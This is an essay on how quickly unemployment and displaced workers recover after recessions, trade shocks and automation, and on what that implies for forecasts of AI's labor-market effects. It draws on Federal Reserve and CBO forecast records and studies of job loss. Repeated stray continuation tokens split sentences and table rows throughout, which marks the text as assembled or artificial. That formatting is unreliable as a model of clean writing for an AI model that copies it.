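In this equation, unemployment falls by the same percentage every year. The average pace was 0.107, so unemployment fell by about a tenth each year, for example from 10 percent to 9 and then to 8.1. The pace varied a good deal across the first three recoveries, but it was fairly close to this average in all seven since 1961, whether the recession had been mild or severe.

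Suppose unemployment peaks at 10 percent and eventually settles at 5 percent. At the average pace, half of the gap closes in 2.7 years and all of it in about six and a half. Blanchard and Katz found a similar speed for individual states, but those states recovered because workers moved away, which can't explain a national recovery.

Hall and Kudlyak found much the same pace of recovery when they also counted people who had given up looking for work but still wanted a job, and when they looked at 34 other countries. Hall (2020) had earlier noted that unemployment fell steadily despite large differences in monetary and fiscal policy. The recoveries that began in 2003 and 2009 overlapped with the surge in Chinese imports or its aftermath, but the permanent loss of factory jobs did not noticeably slow the fall in national unemployment.

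The estimate depends partly on the method. When Hall and Kudlyak used a statistical model to estimate when each recovery began, the pace dropped to 0.066. At that pace, half of the gap in the example would take more than four years to close. They attribute the lower figure to uncertainty about the dates. Both methods measure only how fast unemployment falls once it has started falling, and can't predict when the decline will start.

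Unemployed people find jobs much faster than the national unemployment rate falls. Hall and Kudlyak (2021), in *Why Has the US Economy Recovered So Consistently from Every Recession*, explain that this is partly because people often go through several short-lived jobs before they find a stable one. Many of the people unemployed later in a recovery also kept their jobs during the crisis or had not yet started work. High unemployment seems to discourage employers from creating jobs, which slows the recovery.

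### Federal Reserve forecasts after 2009

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly asks its senior officials to forecast unemployment. The table shows their forecasts for the last quarter of each year, leaving out the three highest and three lowest. The January 2009 forecasts come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2009), and the November 2009 forecasts come from its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2009). ForexLive reported the 2010 forecasts, and the last set is in the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2011). The outcomes are from the Federal Reserve (2016).

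| Date of forecast | End of 2011 | End of 2012 | End of 2013 | End of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 6.7–7.5% | – | – | – |
| November 2009 | 8.2–8.6% | 6.8–7.5% | – | – |
| November 2010 | 8.9–9.1% | 7.7–8.2% | 6.9–7.4% | – |
| November 2011 | 9.0–9.1% | 8.5–8.7% | 7.8–8.2% | 6.8–7.7% |
| Actual | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

The January 2009 forecast was too low by at least 1.2 percentage points. Officials expected unemployment to end 2009 at 8.5 to 8.8 percent, but by November they expected about 10 percent. Using the middle of each range, the January forecast implied that unemployment would then fall each year by about 9 percent of its level. That is close to the normal pace, so the error arose mostly because officials underestimated the severity of the recession, not because they misjudged the speed of recovery.

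By November 2009 they understood the shock much better, and they expected unemployment to fall by about 11 percent of its level each year until 2012. This time they did expect a slightly faster recovery than the one that occurred. Unemployment fell by about 8 percent a year and ended 2012 between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points higher than forecast.

The forecasts of November 2010 were about right for 2012 and 2013. A year later, after a disappointing 2011, officials cut the expected decline in unemployment to about 7 percent a year, just before the rate began falling by 13 percent a year. By the end of 2014, unemployment was 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points lower than they had forecast. If they had started from the expected rate of 9 percent and reduced it by a tenth each year, they would have forecast 8.1 percent for 2012, 7.3 percent for 2013 and 6.6 percent for 2014. These forecasts would still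 have been too high, but closer to the actual rate in all three years than the ones officials made.

In November 2009 most officials also thought the economy would need five or six years to recover fully, with unemployment settling at 5.0 to 5.2 percent. Unemployment reached 5.0 percent six years later, at the end of 2015, so the officials were right about how long the whole fall would take, though too optimistic about the first three years. In 2011 they again expected a full recovery to take five or six years, but with unemployment settling at 5.2 to 6.0 percent. Unemployment fell to within that range in about three years.

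Errors of this size were normal. Judging by past forecasts, the Federal Reserve expected unemployment three years ahead to be within 1.8 percentage points of the forecast about 70 percent of the time. The errors also went in both directions, so they don't show a consistent bias toward predicting quick recoveries.

The officials were less successful at predicting where unemployment would settle. It kept falling after 2015 and reached 3.5 percent in early 2020, well below any of the long-run ranges above. Hall and Kudlyak likewise found no consistent sign that unemployment levels off as a recovery goes on. Their evidence supports the view that unemployment reliably comes back down after a recession more than the view that it stops at a known level.

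### Forecasts for the end of 2021

Forecasters made a much larger error in the pandemic, when they were too pessimistic. US unemployment jumped from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2020) forecast that it would still be 8.6 percent at the end of 2021. CBO lowered that forecast to 7.6 percent in July, in *An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020), and revised it again the following February (Weidinger, 2021, *CBO Projects Rapid Declines in Unemployment*). The actual figure was 4.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

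| Date of CBO forecast | Forecast for the end of 2021 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 8.6% | 4.4 points too high |
| July 2020 | 7.6% | 3.4 points too high |
| February 2021 | 5.3% | 1.1 points too high |

In July 2020, the Congressional Budget Office did not expect unemployment to fall to 4.4 percent until the end of 2030. Unemployment was below that level by the end of 2021, nine years earlier.

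The steady pace of earlier recoveries would have been a poor guide to the recovery from the pandemic, which was much faster. If unemployment had fallen by a tenth of its level each year from April 2020, as in those recoveries, it would still have been above 12 percent in December 2021, but it was 3.9 percent. The gap between the unemployment rate and its pre-pandemic level halved about every four months.

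Hall and Kudlyak attribute this speed to an unprecedented number of temporary layoffs. Many of the people counted as unemployed in April 2020 were in effect on leave from their jobs, and they went back when their employers reopened. In the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, workers on temporary layoff peaked at just over 2 percent of the labor force.

In May, CBO also said that many layoffs looked temporary, and it expected employers to restore about 30 percent of the lost jobs by the end of 2020. But it based the pace of recovery partly on the last three economic expansions, which had been slow. In its July forecast, the gap between the unemployment rate and its pre-pandemic level halves about every four years from the end of 2021 onward.

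Only part of the error came from misjudging the labor market. CBO's forecasts are averages over many possible outcomes, including further waves of infection, and in 2020 nobody knew when vaccines would arrive. CBO also has to assume that current laws will stay in place, so the May forecast included no major new aid. Congress then passed more aid in December 2020 and another $1.9 trillion in March 2021. The February forecast of 5.3 percent came before the $1.9 trillion package, so if that forecast was sound, the package explains no more than about a quarter of the May error.

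Employment recovered less fully than the unemployment rate. At the end of 2021, unemployment was 0.7 percentage points higher than two years earlier, but the employment-to-population ratio was still 1.8 points lower, at 59.2 percent. CBO had been too pessimistic about the ratio as well, forecasting 56.2 percent. According to Beach (2022), then commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were still 3.6 million fewer payroll jobs in December 2021 than before the pandemic. Some of the missing workers were probably older people who had retired early, as CBO had expected.

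### European unemployment in the 1980s

Europe is the main counterexample. By 1986, unemployment there had been rising for 15 years, after two decades at negligible levels, and economists expected it to stay very high for many years. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, argued that standard theories could not explain effects this persistent. They compared the data with theories rather than dated forecasts, so Europe provides no forecast error to compare with those of the Federal Reserve and CBO. But anyone forecasting from those theories would have expected unemployment to fall much too soon.

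Blanchard and Summers proposed that a shock can change the equilibrium unemployment rate. Their explanation divides workers into insiders, who have jobs and bargain over wages, and outsiders, who don't. If a firm with 100 workers cuts ten in a recession, it could rehire them at the old wage when demand returns. But if the remaining 90 bargain only for themselves, they can negotiate a raise that uses up the gains from the recovery and leaves the firm no reason to hire. The workforce then stays permanently at 90, even though the recession is over.

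*Hysteresis in Unemployment* gives a second explanation for why unemployment can stay high. People who have been out of work for a long time put much less downward pressure on wages than people who lost their jobs recently. If many of the unemployed have been out of work for years, high unemployment may no longer hold wages down enough to encourage hiring.

A forecaster who correctly estimates how fast unemployment moves toward its equilibrium rate can still be wrong about where it ends up if the equilibrium shifts. Suppose unemployment is 10 percent and the equilibrium rate is 5 percent. Each year, unemployment falls by half of the gap between them, while the equilibrium rate rises by a fifth of the gap. After one year unemployment is 7.5 percent, as a forecaster would have predicted by assuming that the gap halves each year and the equilibrium stays at 5 percent. But the two rates converge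 at about 6.4 percent, so unemployment never returns to 5 percent.

Hall and Kudlyak's results for other countries, including France, Italy and the United Kingdom, do not necessarily contradict this account, because a country can recover at the normal pace every time and still end up with higher unemployment. Suppose a crisis raises unemployment from 4 to 8 percent. Three years of normal recovery bring it down to 5.8 percent, and then a second crisis adds another 4 points, taking it to almost 10 percent. A study of recoveries would show a steady decline after each crisis, even though unemployment was rising from one crisis to the next. Of the other countries, only Canada has a record nearly as long as the American one.

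A disruption can therefore last either because the labor market recovers slowly or because further shocks arrive before the first has faded, as they might if AI displaced one occupation after another.

### Places and workers that stayed behind

Even in the United States, the national recovery did not reach everyone. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, used administrative records to follow people from 2007 to 2015, when unemployment fell to 5.0 percent. Yagan compared people who had lived in areas hit hard by the 2007–2009 recession with people from areas hit less hard. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment had risen, working-age people were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015.

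If unemployment rose by 8 percentage points in one city and 3 in another, people from the first city were at least 1.5 percentage points less likely to be working six years after the recession ended. The losses were larger for older people and low earners.

An earlier version of the study, which Equitable Growth summarized, compared two million workers at the same firms in different places. By 2014, local unemployment rates had converged, but workers who had started in the harder-hit places were still less likely to have a job. Yagan's evidence suggests that they had left the labor force, so unemployment rates could recover even though these workers had not returned to work. Hall and Kudlyak's broader measures don't fix this omission, because they add only people who still want a job.

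Yagan found the pattern most consistent with a general loss of skills while out of work or a lasting shortage of local jobs. It was less consistent with a loss of skills useful only at the old employer or a fall in people's willingness to move.

The local effect, scaled up to the whole country, accounts for over half of the age-adjusted fall in employment between 2007 and 2015. This national figure is less certain than the local one because, like the estimates for Chinese imports, it depends on an assumption about what would have happened in a place without any shock.

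The recession of 2007 to 2009 was unusually severe, but earlier recessions also did lasting local damage. Hershbein and Stuart (2024), in *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions*, studied US recessions from 1973 to 2009. Areas that lost more jobs in a recession had persistently lower employment, population and earnings per worker afterward than other areas. Their employment-to-population ratios stayed lower too, contrary to what Blanchard and Katz's account would suggest. In an earlier version, *Recessions and Local Labor Market Hysteresis*, they found that population fell less than employment, and that it fell mainly because fewer people moved in. Changes in who lived in these areas explained less than half of the lasting damage.

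These losses are relative, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the study, so they are compatible with a full national recovery after each recession.

### Temporary layoffs and lost occupations

Jobs lost to a fall in demand often come back when demand recovers. When a restaurant closed in April 2020, its cook still had the right skills, lived in the right town and knew the employer. Once customers returned, the restaurant needed a cook again. In an ordinary recession the old employer may not survive, but other restaurants will eventually need cooks. If a machine permanently replaces the cook, rising demand for meals won't bring the job back. The cook has to find a different kind of work, perhaps after retraining, and may have to start at lower pay.

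The steady recoveries before 2020 didn't depend on recalls. When Hall and Kudlyak repeated their analysis for 1967 to 2019 without workers on temporary layoff, unemployment still fell by about a tenth of its level each year. Many of the remaining unemployed had lost their jobs permanently. But a national unemployment rate doesn't distinguish between losing a job and losing an occupation.

When a shock causes both temporary layoffs and permanent job losses, the early recovery can be misleading. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs. Eighty are waiting to be recalled, and unemployment in this group has a half-life of four months. The other 20 worked in an occupation that has disappeared, and unemployment in their group has a half-life of three years.

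| Time since the job losses | Waiting for a recall | Occupation gone | Total still out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 year | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 3 years | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After one year, 26 people are still out of work, which looks like a half-life of about six months. A forecaster who assumed that rate held would expect fewer than two to be out of work after three years, but ten still are, all from the lost occupation.

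The pandemic is therefore a poor model for AI, except where employers cut staff too early and then hire them back. Recoveries from earlier recessions are more useful models. For national unemployment, a half-life of about three years is a reasonable starting point, but only if counted from when AI stops pushing unemployment up. In a recession, unemployment usually stops rising within a year or two. If AI keeps improving and employers keep finding new uses for it, unemployment could rise for much longer before any recovery begins. A forecast for displaced workers needs a longer half-life and has to allow for the possibility that some of them will never work again.

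## Why adjustment was slow in some cases and fast in others

A forecaster can underestimate how long a disruption will last by leaving out the adjustment period, assuming too fast a recovery, or assuming a full recovery that never comes. The table shows which of these errors, if any, occurred in each earlier case.

| Case | Forecast or expectation | What happened | Who, and when | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
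| Dollar against the mark and euro | Clear moves toward PPP within six months | Smaller moves than expected | German professionals' forecasts, 1991–2004 | Return too fast |
| Six currencies against the dollar | Changes over two years | Changes of about the forecast size | Banks' forecasts, 2009–2019 | None |
| NAFTA | US wage changes below 1 percent | Much slower wage growth for the most exposed | Blue-collar workers, 1990–2000 | Adjustment left out |
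| Chinese imports | Almost no change in US wages; easy moves between industries | Employment ratios still lower in 2019 | Exposed commuting zones, 2000–2019 | Adjustment left out |
| Power looms | New work for displaced workers | Real wages more than halved, and the trade disappeared | Handloom weavers, from 1806 | Full return assumed |
| Dial telephones | Up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities; no forecast of their later work | Lasting losses for older operators, little change for newcomers | Women in switching cities, 1920–1940 | No forecast to test |
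| Recession of 2007–2009, as seen in 2009 | Unemployment of 6.8–7.5 percent at the end of 2012 | 7.8 percent | The nation, three years | Return slightly too fast |
| The same recession, as seen in 2011 | 6.8–7.7 percent at the end of 2014 | 5.7 percent | The nation, three years | None (too pessimistic) |
| Pandemic | 8.6 percent at the end of 2021 | 4.2 percent | The nation, 19 months | None (too pessimistic) |
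| European unemployment | A return to low rates, according to standard theories | A 15-year rise | National workforces, to 1986 | Full return assumed |

The forecasts that were too pessimistic were all for national unemployment, which falls whenever employers hire, no matter who gets the job. The most overoptimistic forecasts were largely about particular workers and places.

### Skills and pay that end with the job

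Part of an experienced worker's pay may depend on staying with the same employer. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) gives three reasons. A steelworker may know the equipment of one particular mill, may earn more because of a union, or may have accepted low pay when young in return for higher pay later. A new employer has no reason to pay for any of these.

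The study used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people who had been with one employer for at least six years by 1980 and then left as the firm shrank by 30 percent or more. The table compares the earnings of those who left at the end of 1981 with the earnings of workers who kept their jobs, in 1987 dollars.

| Average annual earnings | Displaced workers | Workers who kept their jobs | Gap |
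|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The loss from displacement is the increase in the earnings gap since the 1970s, which was about $6,300 in 1982 and $5,200 in 1986. If the loss had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have halved about every 15 years. But most of the recovery came in the first few quarters, and the gap then stayed fairly constant. Across all the displaced workers in the study, the loss after five years was about 25 percent of earlier earnings. Even those who found work in the same industry lost a lot, so the loss of industry skills can't be the whole explanation.

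*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to follow men for up to 20 years after a mass layoff. The men were 50 or younger and had worked for their employer for at least three years.

| Earnings loss compared with similar workers | Laid off in an expansion | Laid off in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

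Most people who lose a job find another, so their lost earnings come mainly from lower wages or shorter hours. A forecaster who correctly predicts that displaced workers will soon find jobs could therefore still be wrong to expect their earnings to recover.

Standard models of unemployment miss most of the cost of losing a job. The basic versions that Davis and von Wachter tested produced roughly a tenth of the observed cost. A richer model, in which people restart in low-paid jobs and work their way up, produced less than a quarter. Davis and von Wachter write that these models make job loss "a rather inconsequential event" for the worker. An economist who relied on one would start out strongly expecting a quick recovery, even if the model matched the national unemployment rate well.

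Technological change makes workers' earnings losses after job loss larger. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. When new jobs in an occupation require skills that a displaced worker lacks, the worker moves to an occupation where their old skills are still useful but the pay is lower.

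These studies focus on serious cases by design. US employers laid off about 7 percent of their workers per quarter between 1990 and 2011. Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, job losses do little financial harm. The high-seniority workers in Pennsylvania belonged to a group that made up only about 18 percent of displacements nationally.

The losses are also smaller when researchers count everyone in a shrinking occupation, including people who retire or leave before their jobs disappear. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) followed 2.4 million workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who started in an occupation that later shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5 percent less in total than other workers. In Davis and von Wachter's study, men laid off in an average year lost 12 percent of the value of their future earnings.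 The two figures cover different people and periods, but gradual decline seems to cost the average worker less than a mass layoff.

### Why so few people move away

Autor and colleagues found that Chinese imports reduced migration both into and out of the exposed areas through 2019. One reason may be that many people in manufacturing regions were born in the state where they live and have family there. Economists had expected movement between regions and industries to spread the effects of the imports, as in Blanchard and Katz's account, where a state's unemployment returns to normal because people leave.

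Autor and colleagues cite research showing that less educated Americans did move in response to the rise and fall of coal mining and to mass layoffs. The type of shock also matters. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared US areas exposed to industrial robots with areas exposed to Chinese imports. Both shocks eliminated many manufacturing jobs, but only robots noticeably reduced the local population. The researchers think this is because robots also led to job losses outside manufacturing, while Chinese imports did not. People may be more likely to leave when local shops and warehouses are cutting jobs too.

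Adjustment is slow even where people do move. Amior and Manning (2017), in *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, studied 722 US commuting zones from 1950 onward and estimated that population changes correct about 40 percent of a gap in the local employment rate within ten years. Graduates respond faster than other people, and older workers respond more slowly. But when people leave, some local jobs disappear with them. Allowing for these losses, 68 percent of the gap remains after ten years, a half-life of about 18 years.

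### Waiting for the next generation

If older workers can't change occupations, the economy adjusts only as younger workers enter the growing ones. Adão and colleagues built a model to explain why workers moved into manufacturing occupations so quickly after 1900 and into computer-intensive ones so slowly after 1980. In the model, people already at work have fixed skills, so when wages rise in the growing occupations, they move only if their skills are useful there. People about to start work can choose which skills to learn, based partly on future wages.

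The important difference between the two periods is how similar the skills needed in the growing occupations were to those used in the rest of the economy. A farmhand or laborer in 1900 could do much of what a factory needed, but fewer workers in 1980 had the skills of a scientist or manager. When few older workers can move, wages in the growing occupations rise further, which attracts more newcomers. Adão and colleagues reproduced both transitions by varying only how easily existing workers could move.

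They also considered whether demand for computer skills had simply grown more slowly, but this would not fit, because wages in those occupations rose in the 1980s, long before employment did. Difficulty moving between jobs does not seem to explain the slower adjustment either, since moving was probably harder in 1900 than in 1980, when it less often meant leaving the countryside for a city. Their measure of skill differences is less secure because they lacked detailed records from 1900 and assumed that the occupations that relied most on a given type of task in 1980 had also done so in 1900.

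If every career lasts 40 years, a quarter of the workforce is replaced in ten years and half in 20. When only new workers can enter the growing occupations, the adjustment is therefore only half complete after 20 years, even if every newcomer chooses the right occupation.

AI could slow adjustment further by automating the junior work through which newcomers learn. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which people gain the experience they need for demanding, better-paid tasks by doing simpler ones first. If law firms stop giving new lawyers documents to review, they may save money now but have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years.

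### Brazil's growing losses

A half-life only makes sense if the gap is shrinking. After Brazil cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, the gaps between its regions grew instead. *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) compared formal jobs, meaning those registered with the government, in regions whose industries lost a lot of tariff protection and regions whose industries lost little. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten.

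Suppose that, ten years after the tariff cuts, earnings in a hard-hit region were 2 percent lower than they would have been without them. A forecaster who assumed that the loss halves every ten years would expect it to shrink to 1 percent after another ten years. If the region followed the Brazilian pattern, the loss would grow to 6 percent.

Standard theory predicts the opposite, because workers should leave for better-paid regions and employers should move in to hire cheaper labor. This may not happen, partly because employers also adjust slowly. A factory owner who would not build a new plant in the region may still keep the old one running until its machines wear out. Each closure then takes business from local suppliers, which makes the area less attractive to other firms. If the workers stay, demand for labor can keep falling for years after the tariffs stop changing.

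An early version of Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* found that the losses leveled off in the late 2000s. Joblessness rose for a time, then fell somewhat as many people who had lost formal jobs found informal, unregistered work. The United States has less informal work for displaced workers to fall back on, so the same shock might have different effects there. The estimates are also relative, like those for NAFTA and Chinese imports.

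### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Studies of industrial robots show how two countries adjusted to the same technology. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the US employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) studied Germany from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total local employment. Manufacturing lost jobs there too, but business services gained enough to offset the loss.

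Robots did not make German manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many moved to a different occupation at the same workplace, and manufacturing employment fell because firms hired fewer young people. A German worker retrained by the same firm may keep much of the pay and skills tied to that firm, which an American worker who has to find a new employer may lose.

Institutions are a plausible reason for the difference. German workers often have elected representatives at their firms, and unions can accept lower raises in exchange for job security. But Germany also makes many of the robots it uses, and its manufacturers did well in export markets over the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its labor laws.

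Other evidence suggests that institutions matter less for total earnings. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) found a loss of 4.7 percent for 2007 to 2024, close to the 5 percent loss in shrinking US occupations. For Sweden, Michaels and coauthors estimated a loss of 2 to 5 percent between 1986 and 2013, with much larger losses for people who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale. The three countries had similar losses despite very different unions and welfare systems, but the losses took different forms. American workers in shrinking occupations worked slightly more than others but earned less, while part of the Swedish loss came from unemployment and retraining.

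### How AI compares with the earlier shocks

AI affects a wider range of work than looms, telephone switches or Chinese imports did, including some of the jobs displaced workers might otherwise move into. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) lists customer service, routine coding, legal clerking, translation and data processing among the tasks AI can replace. A translator who turns to editing or customer service may find that AI can do that work too.

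AI may first disrupt places that can adjust more easily. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) projects that 84 of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will reach at least a moderate risk of displacement by 2026, based on the tasks in each occupation rather than a count of lost jobs. If AI does affect such places first, it will begin in areas with many graduates and employers. Educated areas recovered much better from Chinese imports than factory towns did. A small city that depends on one call center would be in a much weaker position.

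How fast AI will displace workers is harder to judge. Goldman Sachs economists expect it to displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). Spread evenly, that is about 0.65 percent a year, a small fraction of the ordinary layoff rate. If the same number of people lost their jobs in two years, the rate would be more than 3 percent a year, and retraining programs could run out of places, as they do in Levy Yeyati's model.

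The greatest difference may be that AI has no obvious stopping point. Brazil's tariffs stopped falling, China's share of the US market leveled off around 2010, and a city could switch to dial telephones only once, but AI keeps improving. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the wages of workers whom AI can replace are tied to the price of AI, so they keep falling as AI becomes more productive. In the model, everyone finds work and there are no calendar dates, so it can't show how long people would be unemployed. But the wage gap between these workers and others can keep widening even when the labor market clears at every moment.

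### When new shocks arrive before the old gap closes

Amior and Manning's work helps explain why a gap can last for decades even though people respond to it. The US commuting zones with the highest employment rates in 1980 grew much faster over the next 30 years than those with the lowest, as people moved toward jobs. Yet most of the zones with low rates in 1980 still had low rates in 2010. A half-life of 18 years is too short to explain this on its own. They explain it as a "race" between employment and population, in which places that lose jobs in one decade tend to lose more in the next, so the population never catches up.

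The process can be written as:

gap after ten years = 0.68 × current gap + effect of new shocks

Suppose a shock lowers a town's employment ratio by 2 points. The middle column of the table shows what happens if no other shock follows. In the right-hand column, a new shock arrives every ten years, each 70 percent as large as the last. That percentage is within the range Amior and Manning needed to match the data.

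| Years since the first shock | One shock | A new, smaller shock every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |

The town recovers from each shock at the same speed in both columns. But in the right-hand column, its employment ratio is lower after 30 years than it was just after the first shock. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the town had not adjusted at all. A forecaster who knew the correct half-life but expected only one shock would predict a gap of 0.6 points instead of 2.6.

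AI could have this effect on occupations as well as towns. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects an uneven series of transitions, some of them rapid, over years and probably decades, but not persistent mass unemployment. These views are compatible because national unemployment can stay low if each transition affects a different small group and most people find work before the next one. Unemployment would rise if the transitions came faster than people could find new jobs, or if they repeatedly affected the same people.

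### What could make adjustment to AI faster

Many workers may not have to change jobs. Berger expects AI to change the tasks within occupations more than it moves people between them. If that is right, more workers may adjust as German manufacturing workers did, by doing different work for the same employer. They would keep their seniority and their knowledge of the firm.

Those who do lose their jobs may be better placed than the factory workers of the 2000s. In the Goldman Sachs study that Lichtenberg describes, economists used four decades of US surveys to follow people who had lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology. Over the next ten years, their earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced. But the total loss was about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupations more easily. Workers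 like these hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI. But their advantage could shrink if AI also takes over the more analytical work that they used to move into.

Adjustment would also be faster if the new jobs used skills that people already have. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* gives the example of a former paralegal who knows enough contract law to spot a clause that an AI agent has invented. Learning to use AI tools is much quicker than learning the law, so the paralegal could start soon. But such a job lasts only until AI stops making mistakes that a paralegal can catch, and the worker may then have to move again.

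Easier movement between jobs also makes a large difference in models. In *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026), slow movement between industries leaves US labor gaps of about 0.5 to 0.7 percent of employment, while fast movement reduces them almost to zero. These gaps measure the pressure to adjust, not actual unemployment.

Finally, workers recover better when other employers are hiring. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a man laid off when unemployment is 5 percent earns about 18 percent less in the third year after the layoff, and 26 percent less if unemployment is 9 percent. Companies tend to cut routine jobs during recessions, according to the Goldman Sachs study. If they wait for the next recession to replace people with AI, many of those people will be looking for work when few employers are hiring.

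## How AI forecasts set the speed of adjustment

How economists forecast AI's economic effects largely determines whether the forecast can show a long disruption. Some estimates leave out the years of adjustment, some models assume everyone stays employed, and a few follow workers from month to month. In surveys, economists forecast employment directly and don't have to model how it reaches that level.

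### Estimates with no path for workers

One of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. As the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes it, AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same approach for part of their own model:

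productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × cost saving

Suppose labor earns 60 percent of income, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and it cuts costs where they use it by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. The gain is then 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

Nothing in the formula represents unemployment. The result is the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them work faster, and whether displaced workers find new jobs in a week or in ten years. Dividing the total by a number of years gives only an annual rate of change in productivity.

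Other forecasts do give dates. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. But as with NAFTA, a forecast of national output can be right even if some workers take decades to recover.

A forecaster could also describe the economy of 2035 with one of the full-employment growth models that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, but full employment that year would be an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

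Warnings of mass unemployment can also leave out how unemployment would change over time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. That warning doesn't specify whether unemployment would stay that high for one year or twenty.

Esposito and Zhang's model does include a path, but it follows hours of work, not the people who lose their jobs.

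### Layoffs and the search for other work

In a paper published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues also model workers, month by month until the start of 2030. They divide US workers into those with cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up about 62 percent, and everyone else. In the model, AI directly affects only the cognitive jobs. As it spreads, employers want fewer cognitive workers. They want more of the others, such as electricians and cooks, because a richer economy buys more of what those workers produce.

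Suppose employers have 1,000 cognitive workers and want only 980 next month at the current wage. In a normal month about six people quit, so employers leave those jobs unfilled and lay off another 14 people. People quit less when jobs are hard to find. If the chance of finding a job halved, fewer than five would quit and employers would lay off about 15.

Laid-off workers then look for jobs in both groups, but they are at a disadvantage outside their own. In the model, this disadvantage is a search discount, set at 0.17 in normal times, so 100 former office workers compete for jobs outside cognitive work as if there were only 17 of them.

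The 0.17 comes from US survey data for 2010 to 2019. Of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19 percent found it outside cognitive work, odds of 0.23 to 1. Of unemployed workers from other occupations who found a job, 11 percent found it in cognitive work, odds of 0.12 to 1. If employers hire faster in one type of work than the other, one of these odds rises and the other falls. Multiplying the two odds cancels this effect, and the square root of the product is 0.17.

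Korinek and colleagues use a discount of 0.17 for modest change, 0.08 for substantial change and 0.04 for extreme change. They have some evidence for the 0.08 figure. Unemployed managers and professionals who find work leave cognitive occupations only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers, which implies a discount of about 0.09 for the first group. Leaving cognitive occupations is probably harder still when many people try to do it at once. The 0.04 figure is an assumption, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure it.

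The remaining friction is how fast employers in the growing occupations advertise jobs. Each month, they post openings for 10 percent of their worker shortage in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial one and 50 percent in the extreme one. If they filled openings at their usual rate and needed no workers beyond that shortage, it would halve every 6.6 months, 2.4 months or one month, respectively.

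So the scenario with the most displacement also has the fastest hiring response. This may be reasonable in an economy growing by 15 percent a year, but it is another assumption. A slower response would mean more unemployment, and the paper's robustness checks don't vary the speed of the response.

The table shows the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
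|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

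Normal unemployment in the model is 3.8 percent, and even the substantial scenario raises it to just 4.6 percent, the rate the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2026. Only the extreme scenario reaches the range Amodei gave.

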